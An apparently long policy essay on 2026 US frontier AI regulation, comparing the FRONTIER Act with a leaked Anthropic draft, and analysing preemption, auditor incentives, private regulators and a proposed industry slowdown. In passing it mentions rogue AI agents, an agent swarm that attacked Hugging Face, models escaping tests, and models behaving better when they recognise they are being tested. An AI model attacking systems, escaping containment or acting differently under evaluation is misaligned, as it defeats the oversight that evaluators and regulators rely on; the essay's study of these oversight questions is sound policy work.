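Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

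Under FRONTIER, the model is offline during a dispute, whereas under Anthropic's draft it stays available until a judge acts. A mistaken block wastes money and time, but a mistaken release could do far more harm, which may be irreversible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues for this reason that the block should come first and the argument afterwards.

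Developers should like the FRONTIER clause that makes its emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. A developer can sue over any other attempt. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as military procurement. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft also barred other agencies and officials from suspending models, although the company says the draft would not have affected national security powers or export controls.

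FRONTIER also limits the Commerce Department's power to update the rules. The department can demand more of the developers already covered, but it can only raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If engineers learn to build a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, the department can't bring the model's developer under the law. Only Congress could fill that gap, because the preemption clause protects every AI developer, however small, from state rules.

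### A company protecting itself, or a rushed translation

Critics see the draft as self-serving. Hashim writes that it reads as though Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, though he credits it with good provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. He also thinks the timing made the draft worse, because legislators had written FRONTIER before the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, and by October they had more reason to pass a strong bill than a weak one.

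Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language because federal policymakers had wanted to see what a bill might look like. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can over dangerous workplaces, and that the legal threshold must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

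Mowshowitz objects that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without even notifying the employer, which is much closer to letting it block first than Anthropic's draft was. He also argues that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so the department would have to rely on that evaluator's evidence in court.

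Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his account in a December post on X. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates the post in full. He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the language and that he had told his team to go ahead. He said he had not read the result because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass a bill. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes. The team had made the text look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* summarises the post as an admission that the team went beyond its task.

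The explanation is believable, but it doesn't settle much. A company's staff know what their employer wants even if the chief executive doesn't read every line, and a hurried draft may reveal their assumptions better than a polished one. But a company determined to get this text enacted would probably have had its chief executive lobby for it, as Amodei did over SB 1047.

Amodei also recalls reading public choice economics in 2024 to see whether warnings about regulatory capture made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics who invoke it against AI regulation mostly make no sense. That is a reasonable reply to people who think safety laws are a plot to crush startups, but less so to people who worry that companies will weaken the laws, as Hashim accuses Anthropic of trying to do.

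The columnist Timothy Carney argues that "capture" is the wrong word when firms write the rules themselves. The word does suggest that someone else made the rules and the company then took control of them. Carpenter and Moss would have a different reason to avoid it, because their test for capture requires an actual shift in policy and the draft has changed no law. The draft was an attempt to influence Congress, and its motive remains an open question.

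### Why a company that wants regulation might write weak powers

A developer can sincerely want the government to stop dangerous models and still fear what this government would do with that power. Anthropic had particular reason for this fear because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Mowshowitz adds that the government had in practice already blocked one of the company's models, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that he calls terrible.

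A developer that earns $40 billion a year from one model would lose nearly $5 billion during a 45-day block, even if a court later sided with the company. An administration could therefore use the threat of a block to extract a favour without issuing an order.

An invented example shows how this fear affects the choice of court procedure. Suppose one dangerous model will appear over ten years and do $20 billion of damage unless the government blocks it. If courts defer to the Secretary, a justified block succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but an order issued for political reasons also survives 60 per cent of the time. If courts decide for themselves, those rates fall to 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Each political order that survives costs $5 billion.

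Refusing deference then adds $7 billion to the expected damage from the dangerous model and saves $2.75 billion for each political order the government attempts. The country does better with deference unless it expects at least three such attempts. A company that would bear only a tenth of the disaster's cost, but all of the cost of a political order, loses $700 million from refusing deference and saves $2.75 billion per attempt, so it will want the sceptical court if it expects even one.

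The clause that angered critics most is weak evidence of motive, because a public-spirited company that expected three attempts would write the same clause as a selfish company that expected one.

Amodei also defends judicial approval by arguing that an agency with arbitrary power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may approve more of them, while an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be stricter. He admits that this can look like a company defending its own interests. The argument has some merit, because an official who can block a model for no reason can also approve one after a phone call. But FRONTIER already makes the Secretary give written reasons that a court can review. Anthropic's draft would have made the department prove everything from scratch, giving officials who expected to lose a good reason not to try to block a model.

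American chemical regulation is a discouraging precedent. A 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency ban dangerous chemicals, but required it to support each ban with substantial evidence and choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it. Having to satisfy a demanding court made the agency so cautious that it did not try to ban another existing chemical under that power until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

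### How an outsider could tell the motives apart

Fear of an arbitrary government explains some of the other clauses less well. It is a good reason to limit what an official can do to one company, but a much weaker reason to stop the Commerce Department from ever setting general standards, since the department would have to write them in public and apply them to Anthropic's rivals as well. It also doesn't explain why a court should weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The ban on state suspensions fits this explanation poorly too. One might expect a company that distrusts the federal government to value the states as a second safeguard for the public, though it could fear fifty arbitrary governments more than one.

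These clauses look more like an effort to keep costs down. The provisions Hashim praised suggest otherwise, because rules on security and automated research would burden Anthropic as much as anyone. Cimino suggests that Anthropic also wanted to write a bill that could pass. He says some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation.

Anthropic's earlier conduct counts in its favour. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in June 2025, although a freeze would have saved his company money. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework proposing that governments have the power to block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework as an attempt to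 set the terms of the debate.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also promised in the framework to defend state rules unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. This promise is weaker than it seems, because a federal law that copied the proposal would meet the condition no matter how much stronger state laws had become.

Legislators could learn more about Anthropic's motive by offering it a deal that removes the fear of abuse without reducing the cost of compliance. They could keep the Secretary's power under FRONTIER to block a model before a court hearing, but give the developer a hearing within a week and compensation if the judge finds that the Secretary acted in bad faith. They could also require the Secretary to treat similar models from different companies alike. A company that mainly feared abuse should accept, since it would be much better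 protected, while one that mainly wanted to avoid being blocked would find a new objection, because a justified order would cost it just as much.

### Preemption as a bargain

Companies want federal preemption partly for the good reason that meeting one set of reporting rules is cheaper than meeting fifty, and the extra forms make nobody safer. Even as it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Safety advocates can therefore offer to stop pursuing state laws in return for a stronger federal one.

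Advocates would be trading away the right to keep trying. A developer that must obey a strict law in one large state may well follow it everywhere, so advocates need to win only once. The invented safety rule is worth $3.3 billion to the public and costs developers $1 billion. If ten states each have a 15 per cent chance of passing it, the chance that at least one does is about 80 per cent, and the expected benefit is about $2.6 billion. The true figure would be lower, because the same lobbyists would oppose the rule in all ten states.

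Suppose Congress now offers a stricter rule, worth $4.4 billion, that overrides the states. Advocates should accept it only if they think the chance that the federal government will enforce it is above 60 per cent. For a federal rule no better than the states' version, that chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

Companies can gain from the same deal. Without it, they expect to pay $800 million to comply with the state rule and perhaps another $500 million to satisfy states with different forms and deadlines. If the stricter federal rule costs them $1.2 billion, they save $100 million. The trade is worth making when most of the companies' savings come from less duplication rather than from weaker duties, which would leave the public less protected.

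Amodei's account of state lawmaking shows what advocates would give up. He writes that SB 53 let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company helped Illinois pass the strongest law in the country. Those later bills would have been much harder to pass, and perhaps pointless, if Congress had overridden California in 2025. He has an interest in making Anthropic look influential, but one would expect this sequence when a state can copy another state's law and add to it.

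FRONTIER's timing makes the trade riskier. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. The duty to undergo outside assessment begins at least a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an organisation to do the work. If an unwilling administration never licensed one, the assessments would never begin, and states still couldn't require their own.

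The sponsors did keep a role for states in enforcement. A state attorney general can opt in to receive reports, and can sue for penalties if the federal government hasn't already done so. Many state attorneys general are elected and want to be governor, so some would have a personal reason to bring a popular case against a big technology company. That protects against a passive Commerce Department. But a federal attorney general who wanted to shield a company could block state suits by suing first, then settle for a small penalty.

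### Sunset clauses, federal minimums and who has the upper hand

A sunset clause, which sets an end date on preemption, lets advocates trade away the states' powers for a limited time. The June draft did this for three years, as did policy writer Dean Ball's model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which paired transparency duties with a "national learning period". A sunset helps advocates because Congress finds it easier to do nothing than to pass a law. Companies then need a new majority to keep the states' powers suspended, and may have to offer something for it, whereas under permanent preemption advocates would need a new majority to restore those powers.

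Companies often find that majority. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. By then a large industry and its customers were used to the exemption, much as Callander's account of growing political power would predict. Three years is also a long time in AI. A sunset therefore helps safety advocates, but much less than its wording suggests. It helps more if only the preemption expires and the federal duties continue.

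A federal minimum that states may exceed would suit advocates better, because they would gain a national standard and give up nothing. In his December post, Amodei said that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, not a ceiling. This position goes against a developer's interest, because the developer would have to comply with the federal rules and still face stricter state ones. If Anthropic holds to it when a real bill is at stake, that will be good evidence of sincerity. But a pure floor offers the other companies nothing, so they would fight it, as would the members of Congress who want preemption in return for their votes.

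A mixed arrangement might attract more of them. Congress could require every state to accept one federal form and one reporting deadline, while leaving states free to set tougher limits on what developers may release. That would remove most of the pointless duplication. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal rule on the same subject is in force. Companies that wanted relief from state laws would then have a reason to press the Commerce Department to act, instead of hoping it would not. The 2016 chemicals law delays preemption in roughly this way. A state generally loses the power to add its own restrictions on a chemical once the federal agency has evaluated it and reached a final decision, though many older state rules survive.

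No such bargain was close in the autumn of 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law in early December, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

The November elections gave Democrats control of that Congress, and their House commission had opposed the three-year preemption in June. They have less reason than the Republicans did to give up the states' powers for little in return. President Trump can still veto a bill, so a law will probably need support from both parties, and some form of preemption is the concession most likely to win Republican votes. Delay helps the advocates for now, because each strong state law makes a single federal rule more valuable to the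 companies. That would change if the companies persuaded Congress to slip a bare preemption clause into a larger bill that members felt they had to pass. Amodei says Anthropic has already helped defeat several attempts at federal preemption.

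## Outside auditors for AI companies: who chooses and pays them

While Congress argued over a federal law, the White House persuaded six AI companies to promise outside audits. An outside auditor is an organisation, separate from the developer, that checks the developer's models and safety practices. How much people can trust its reports depends a good deal on who chooses and pays it, and under this voluntary deal the developer does both.

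### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should then receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

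The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The audit has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time, wait years for a report and still keep its promise.

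A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). An administration that buys AI and controls chip exports can hurt a company without a written penalty. But nobody can predict what would trigger such a punishment, and the trigger might have little to do with audits.

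Both sides had reasons to sign anyway. Trump could show voters that he was acting on AI five weeks before the midterm elections, and the companies could cite the accord when legislators proposed something stricter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He has a point, because even a weak shared promise gives each company some assurance that its rivals will pay for auditors too.

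Fortune (2023) reported that seven companies had made safety commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing. Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

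A company that breaks a promise can still be sued under consumer-protection laws, which forbid deceptive claims such as advertising an audit that never happened. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. A company that follows this advice will probably promise less and use vaguer words.

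Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them.

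Both articles come from people who sell audits, and their call for accreditation fits Stigler's argument that occupations seek licensing to limit competition. Strict accreditation might keep out small research groups that know how to test a model for dangerous abilities but have never certified a company's accounts or password security. Desai does say that AI audits need both people who understand how models behave and assurance professionals, but whoever writes the entry requirements will decide how many of each there are.

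### Auditors in the two federal texts

The FRONTIER Act would require big developers to have annual audits, and the very largest to also be assessed by a federally licensed organisation. Licensing is the Act's main improvement on the accord, because the risk of losing its licence gives an assessor a reason not to simply please its client. But developers would still hire their own annual auditors.

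Anthropic's leaked draft also relied on evaluators that the developer chose. An evaluator that wrote a lenient report to keep its client would have done more damage under the draft than under FRONTIER, because the Commerce Department might have had little other evidence to show a judge.

An auditor's duty to report is useful only if the report reaches someone who will act on it. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Directors have some reason to read it, since they may be sued if they ignore a warning, but they also answer to shareholders who want the next model released. Requiring the auditor to send serious findings to the government at the same time would make them much harder to suppress.

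Since both texts override state rules on outside audits, no state could try a better system if Congress chose a poor one.

### What honesty costs an auditor

An invented example shows the conflict of interest. An auditor finds that a developer's safeguards don't work. If it reports this, it has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $10 million. If it writes a clean report, it keeps the client, but it will lose $50 million in damages and business if the truth comes out.

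Let *q* be the chance that an honest report loses the client, *R* the client's value, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if so. Honesty costs *q* × *R* on average, and lying costs *p* × *L*, so honesty pays only if

*p* ≥ (*q* × *R*) / *L*

Here *q* × *R* is $5 million and *L* is $50 million, so honesty is financially worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is at least 10 per cent.

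That figure could easily be higher in the AI industry. There are only a handful of frontier developers to sell to, and an auditor known for being strict with one may deter others. If a bad report put three $10 million clients at the same risk, exposure would have to be at least 30 per cent likely. A small auditor might also be judgment-proof, meaning its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. If the auditor has only $8 million to lose, the required chance rises to nearly 63 per cent.

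The actual chance of exposure may be low, because broken safeguards against a catastrophe can go unnoticed for years, until they are needed. If the safeguards have a 1 per cent chance of being needed each year, and nobody checks the auditor's work, a false report has only about a 5 per cent chance of being exposed within five years, so the auditor in the example would do better to lie.

Few auditors would make this calculation, and fewer would lie outright. Desai describes a subtler problem, in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests only what the developer asked it to and issues a favourable report. Every sentence in the report may be true, but customers could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. Developers' own staff face pressure too. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their dealings with the evaluator METR. The dismissals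 probably made employees less willing to talk to outsiders.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have had to get a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors and close plants that polluted too much.

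Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator's help, and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants, randomly picked 233 to work under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. For the plants under the new rules, they changed several things at once:

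- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants, about a fifth, and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

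The engineers also measured emissions at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, when 59 per cent did. A large majority of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where few of the true readings were. At least 52 of every 93 plants that passed were therefore over the limit, so a clean plant gained almost nothing from passing its audit.

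Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many of them worked under both systems at the same time, and they told the truth about plants in the new one while still reporting too favourably on those that paid them directly. The same auditors behaved differently depending on who paid them, so the old false reports can't be blamed on incompetence or on Gujarat having certified only dishonest people.

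The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, a modest drop relative to the wide differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear now that the regulator knew about them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its auditors.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got nearly the whole package. It also doesn't show that better information is enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reported that more than doubling the regulator's own inspections in Gujarat had little effect on average emissions. Inspectors found more violations, but mostly minor ones that the regulator didn't punish. An AI auditor's honest report would have equally little effect if the agency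 receiving it was unwilling to act.

Accounting provides some evidence that checking auditors' work helps even when the client still chooses the auditor. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the work of accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those that were not. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

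AI models would be easier to back-check than chimneys in one respect, because a second evaluator can run the same tests on an exact copy of the model, while smoke changes from day to day. But Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and a standard way to measure them. There is no agreed limit for the risk of losing control of an AI, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and an auditor paid for matching the back-check might stick to the usual tests instead of looking for new dangers.

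### Credit ratings and the customer who pays

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, show what can happen when the company under review pays the reviewer. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds that were expected to earn S&P larger fees or that had weaker issuers, which is where one would expect a conflict of interest to affect ratings.

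The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Client payment doesn't fully explain this, because many people misjudged the housing market. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang looked for more direct evidence of favouritism. They examined 916 bundles of debt and found that a leading agency had often given its top rating to more of a bundle than its own model supported. The bundles with the largest excess performed worst afterwards.

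The threat of a penalty didn't prevent this. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, without admitting it had broken the law. By then the ratings were about eight years old, and many of the people who had earned bonuses from them had presumably moved on.

Congress came close to trying Gujarat's solution for credit rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota, under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate complex securities. Negotiators replaced it with a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up such a system. Public anger was strong enough to win the Senate vote, but by the time the commission had to decide, the rating agencies were still following the issue and few voters were. A proposal to assign auditors to AI companies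 is likely to meet the same treatment, so its sponsors would do well to put the assignment rule in the law itself.

### Would private regulators resist capture?

Some writers want to go further and let private organisations do most of the regulating. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the results it wanted, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those results.

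The proposal is meant to prevent capture by making a private regulator depend on a government licence as well as its clients' fees. The government can revoke the licence if clients miss the targets. Officials would no longer have to understand every new model, which companies can always explain better, but they would have to be able to tell whether a private regulator was producing good results.

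Judging private regulators by their results works best for harms that happen often. If self-driving cars under one regulator crash twice as much as those under another, a year's figures will probably show it. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. If a lax regulator let the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of no disaster in ten years, and its record would then look as good as a strict regulator's. The government would have to judge private regulators by smaller accidents, such as models escaping from tests, and companies have a reason to hide those.

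Competition could also make oversight worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, the third big rating agency, took more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Competition improves quality when customers want it, but an AI developer choosing a regulator may prefer a lenient one.

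Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used a game-theoretic model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) to study how the government should pay private regulators. They found that paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught can easily fail, because companies learn to behave well under strict regulators and recklessly under lax ones. A strict regulator then catches nobody and earns nothing. They recommend "vigilant" incentives instead, in which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

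In an invented example, strict oversight costs a regulator an extra $4 million per client, and a lax regulator notices only one reckless client in ten.

| Government pays | Strict regulator's average gain per client | Lax regulator's average gain per client |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each reckless client caught | –$4 million | $1 million |
| $10 million always, except for a miss that the government discovers | $6 million | $5.5 million |

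The bottom row assumes that the government discovers half the misses. If it discovered fewer than about 44 per cent, the lax regulator would again earn more. Under vigilant incentives, the government would therefore still have to check AI models itself, though it might need to check only a sample. This mathematical model also uses no data from real regulators.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explicitly bases its argument on public choice theory. Ball expects organised professions to turn a central AI regulator against products that compete with them, so he would rather have several private bodies set standards, with the government authorising and overseeing them. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

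Under Ball's proposal to deter lax certification, the government could revoke a private body's authorisation if it ignored misconduct, and all the developers it had certified would lose their legal protection. A careful developer would then have a financial reason to watch for cheating by other members, and to complain about it or leave the body before its authorisation was revoked.

But the threat to revoke a certifier's authorisation has to be believable. If one private body certified most of the industry, revoking its authorisation would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once, and officials might not dare to do it. Federal prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when they made a deal with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing one of the four remaining big accounting firms. The protection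 from lawsuits also limits one of the likelier ways of discovering a false certificate, because lawsuits force companies to hand over documents.

Voluntary certification has also attracted untrustworthy members before. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from the seal. The Federal Trade Commission later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Ball's scheme might do better because the government would watch the certifiers, but the developers most eager for legal protection may again be the ones most likely to need it.

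### Making an honest report pay

Random assignment and central payment have the strongest evidence, and they stop developers from choosing and directly paying their own auditors. In the invented example, *q* is zero for an auditor that can't lose its client by reporting honestly, so even a tiny chance of exposure gives it a reason to be honest. Developers could still fund the pool through a levy.

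A company might reasonably object to giving its most valuable secrets to an auditor chosen by lottery, and few organisations can test a frontier model competently. A short list of auditors who had passed security and competence checks would address most of these concerns, especially if each company could reject one name on the list. The lottery also protects developers from the government. An official who chose auditors personally could send a hostile one to a company that had annoyed the president, and a random draw would make that much harder.

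Back-checks are the best substitute if companies insist on choosing their auditors. If the government rechecked one audit in five and always caught a false report, an auditor who filed one would have a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, twice the chance needed to keep the auditor in the example honest. If it caught only four false reports in ten, the chance would be 8 per cent, which is slightly too low. The quality of the checks therefore matters as much as their frequency, and an agency with a small staff should probably do a few checks thoroughly.

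Liability is a fairly weak incentive for auditors to be careful, because an auditor can't pay more than it has and may not have to pay until years after the audit. It would work better if auditors had to carry insurance or hold part of their fee in reserve for several years. Publishing audits costs less than any of these measures. If auditors published what they tested, what they left out and what they concluded, with dangerous technical details removed, rival researchers could spot a suspiciously narrow audit without being paid to look.

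The accord has none of these features. The Commerce Department could add some of them by making back-checks and disclosure a condition of holding a FRONTIER licence, but the bill still lets developers choose their annual auditors, as did Anthropic's draft.

An AI company that spends heavily on safety should want a better system, because a clean audit report will be nearly worthless to it if its rivals can buy an identical one. Plants in Gujarat that deserved their clean certificates had the same problem. Without waiting for Congress, the six signatories could pool their audit fees and have an outsider assign qualified auditors at random. A company confident in its safeguards would lose little by proposing this, and would learn something from which of the other five refused.

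## The proposed slowdown among leading AI companies: public good or cartel

An AI company may lose its lead for good if it slows down while its rivals keep going, whereas a stricter audit than theirs would cost it only a little money. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading American developers said they wanted to slow down, provided the others did too. If they meant it, they were trying to solve a collective action problem on behalf of everyone a disaster would hurt. But an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly is also the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent.

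### What the companies proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opened the discussion on 12 September, six weeks after more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to pace AI development. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because he thought a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused a catastrophe. He wrote that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

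His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to bring in countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

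On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most original element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer with a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period. Amodei still opposes a full pause, because he thinks that AI can be built safely, that it would bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait as an experiment and would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

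The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long these measures would delay AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic voluntarily adopted the measures that would slow it less and asked Congress to require everybody to adopt the one that would slow it more. Both a cynical company and a sincere one afraid of falling behind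 would do this.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web, they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The yardstick they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

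perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave two words probabilities of one half and one eighth would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can make it much better at them without improving its text prediction. A developer close to the limit could therefore use it to keep improving a model without its score showing the improvement. The developer would also have a reason to make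 its score look worse, which is easy to do by making the model predict text badly. Kaplan's objections are sound, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer a measure that suits its own models.

### When rivals would wait for each other

A simple game shows what a slowdown needs to last. Two developers decide every few months whether to wait or race. If both wait, each earns *R* = 3. If both race, each earns *P* = 1, because they spend more and take more risks for the same share of the market. If only one races, it earns *T* = 5 and the other earns nothing.

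If the two developers played only once, both would race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. But they play repeatedly, so each can wait as long as the other waits, and race forever once it sees the other racing. Whether this threat deters racing depends on δ, the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, and *L*, the number of rounds a developer can race alone before its rival notices. A developer's δ is lower if it is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

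A developer that always waits earns *R* in every round, worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns *T* for *L* rounds and *P* ever after, which is worth

[*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*] / (1 − δ)

Waiting is at least as good as cheating if *R* ≥ *T* − δ^*L*(*T* − *P*), or

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

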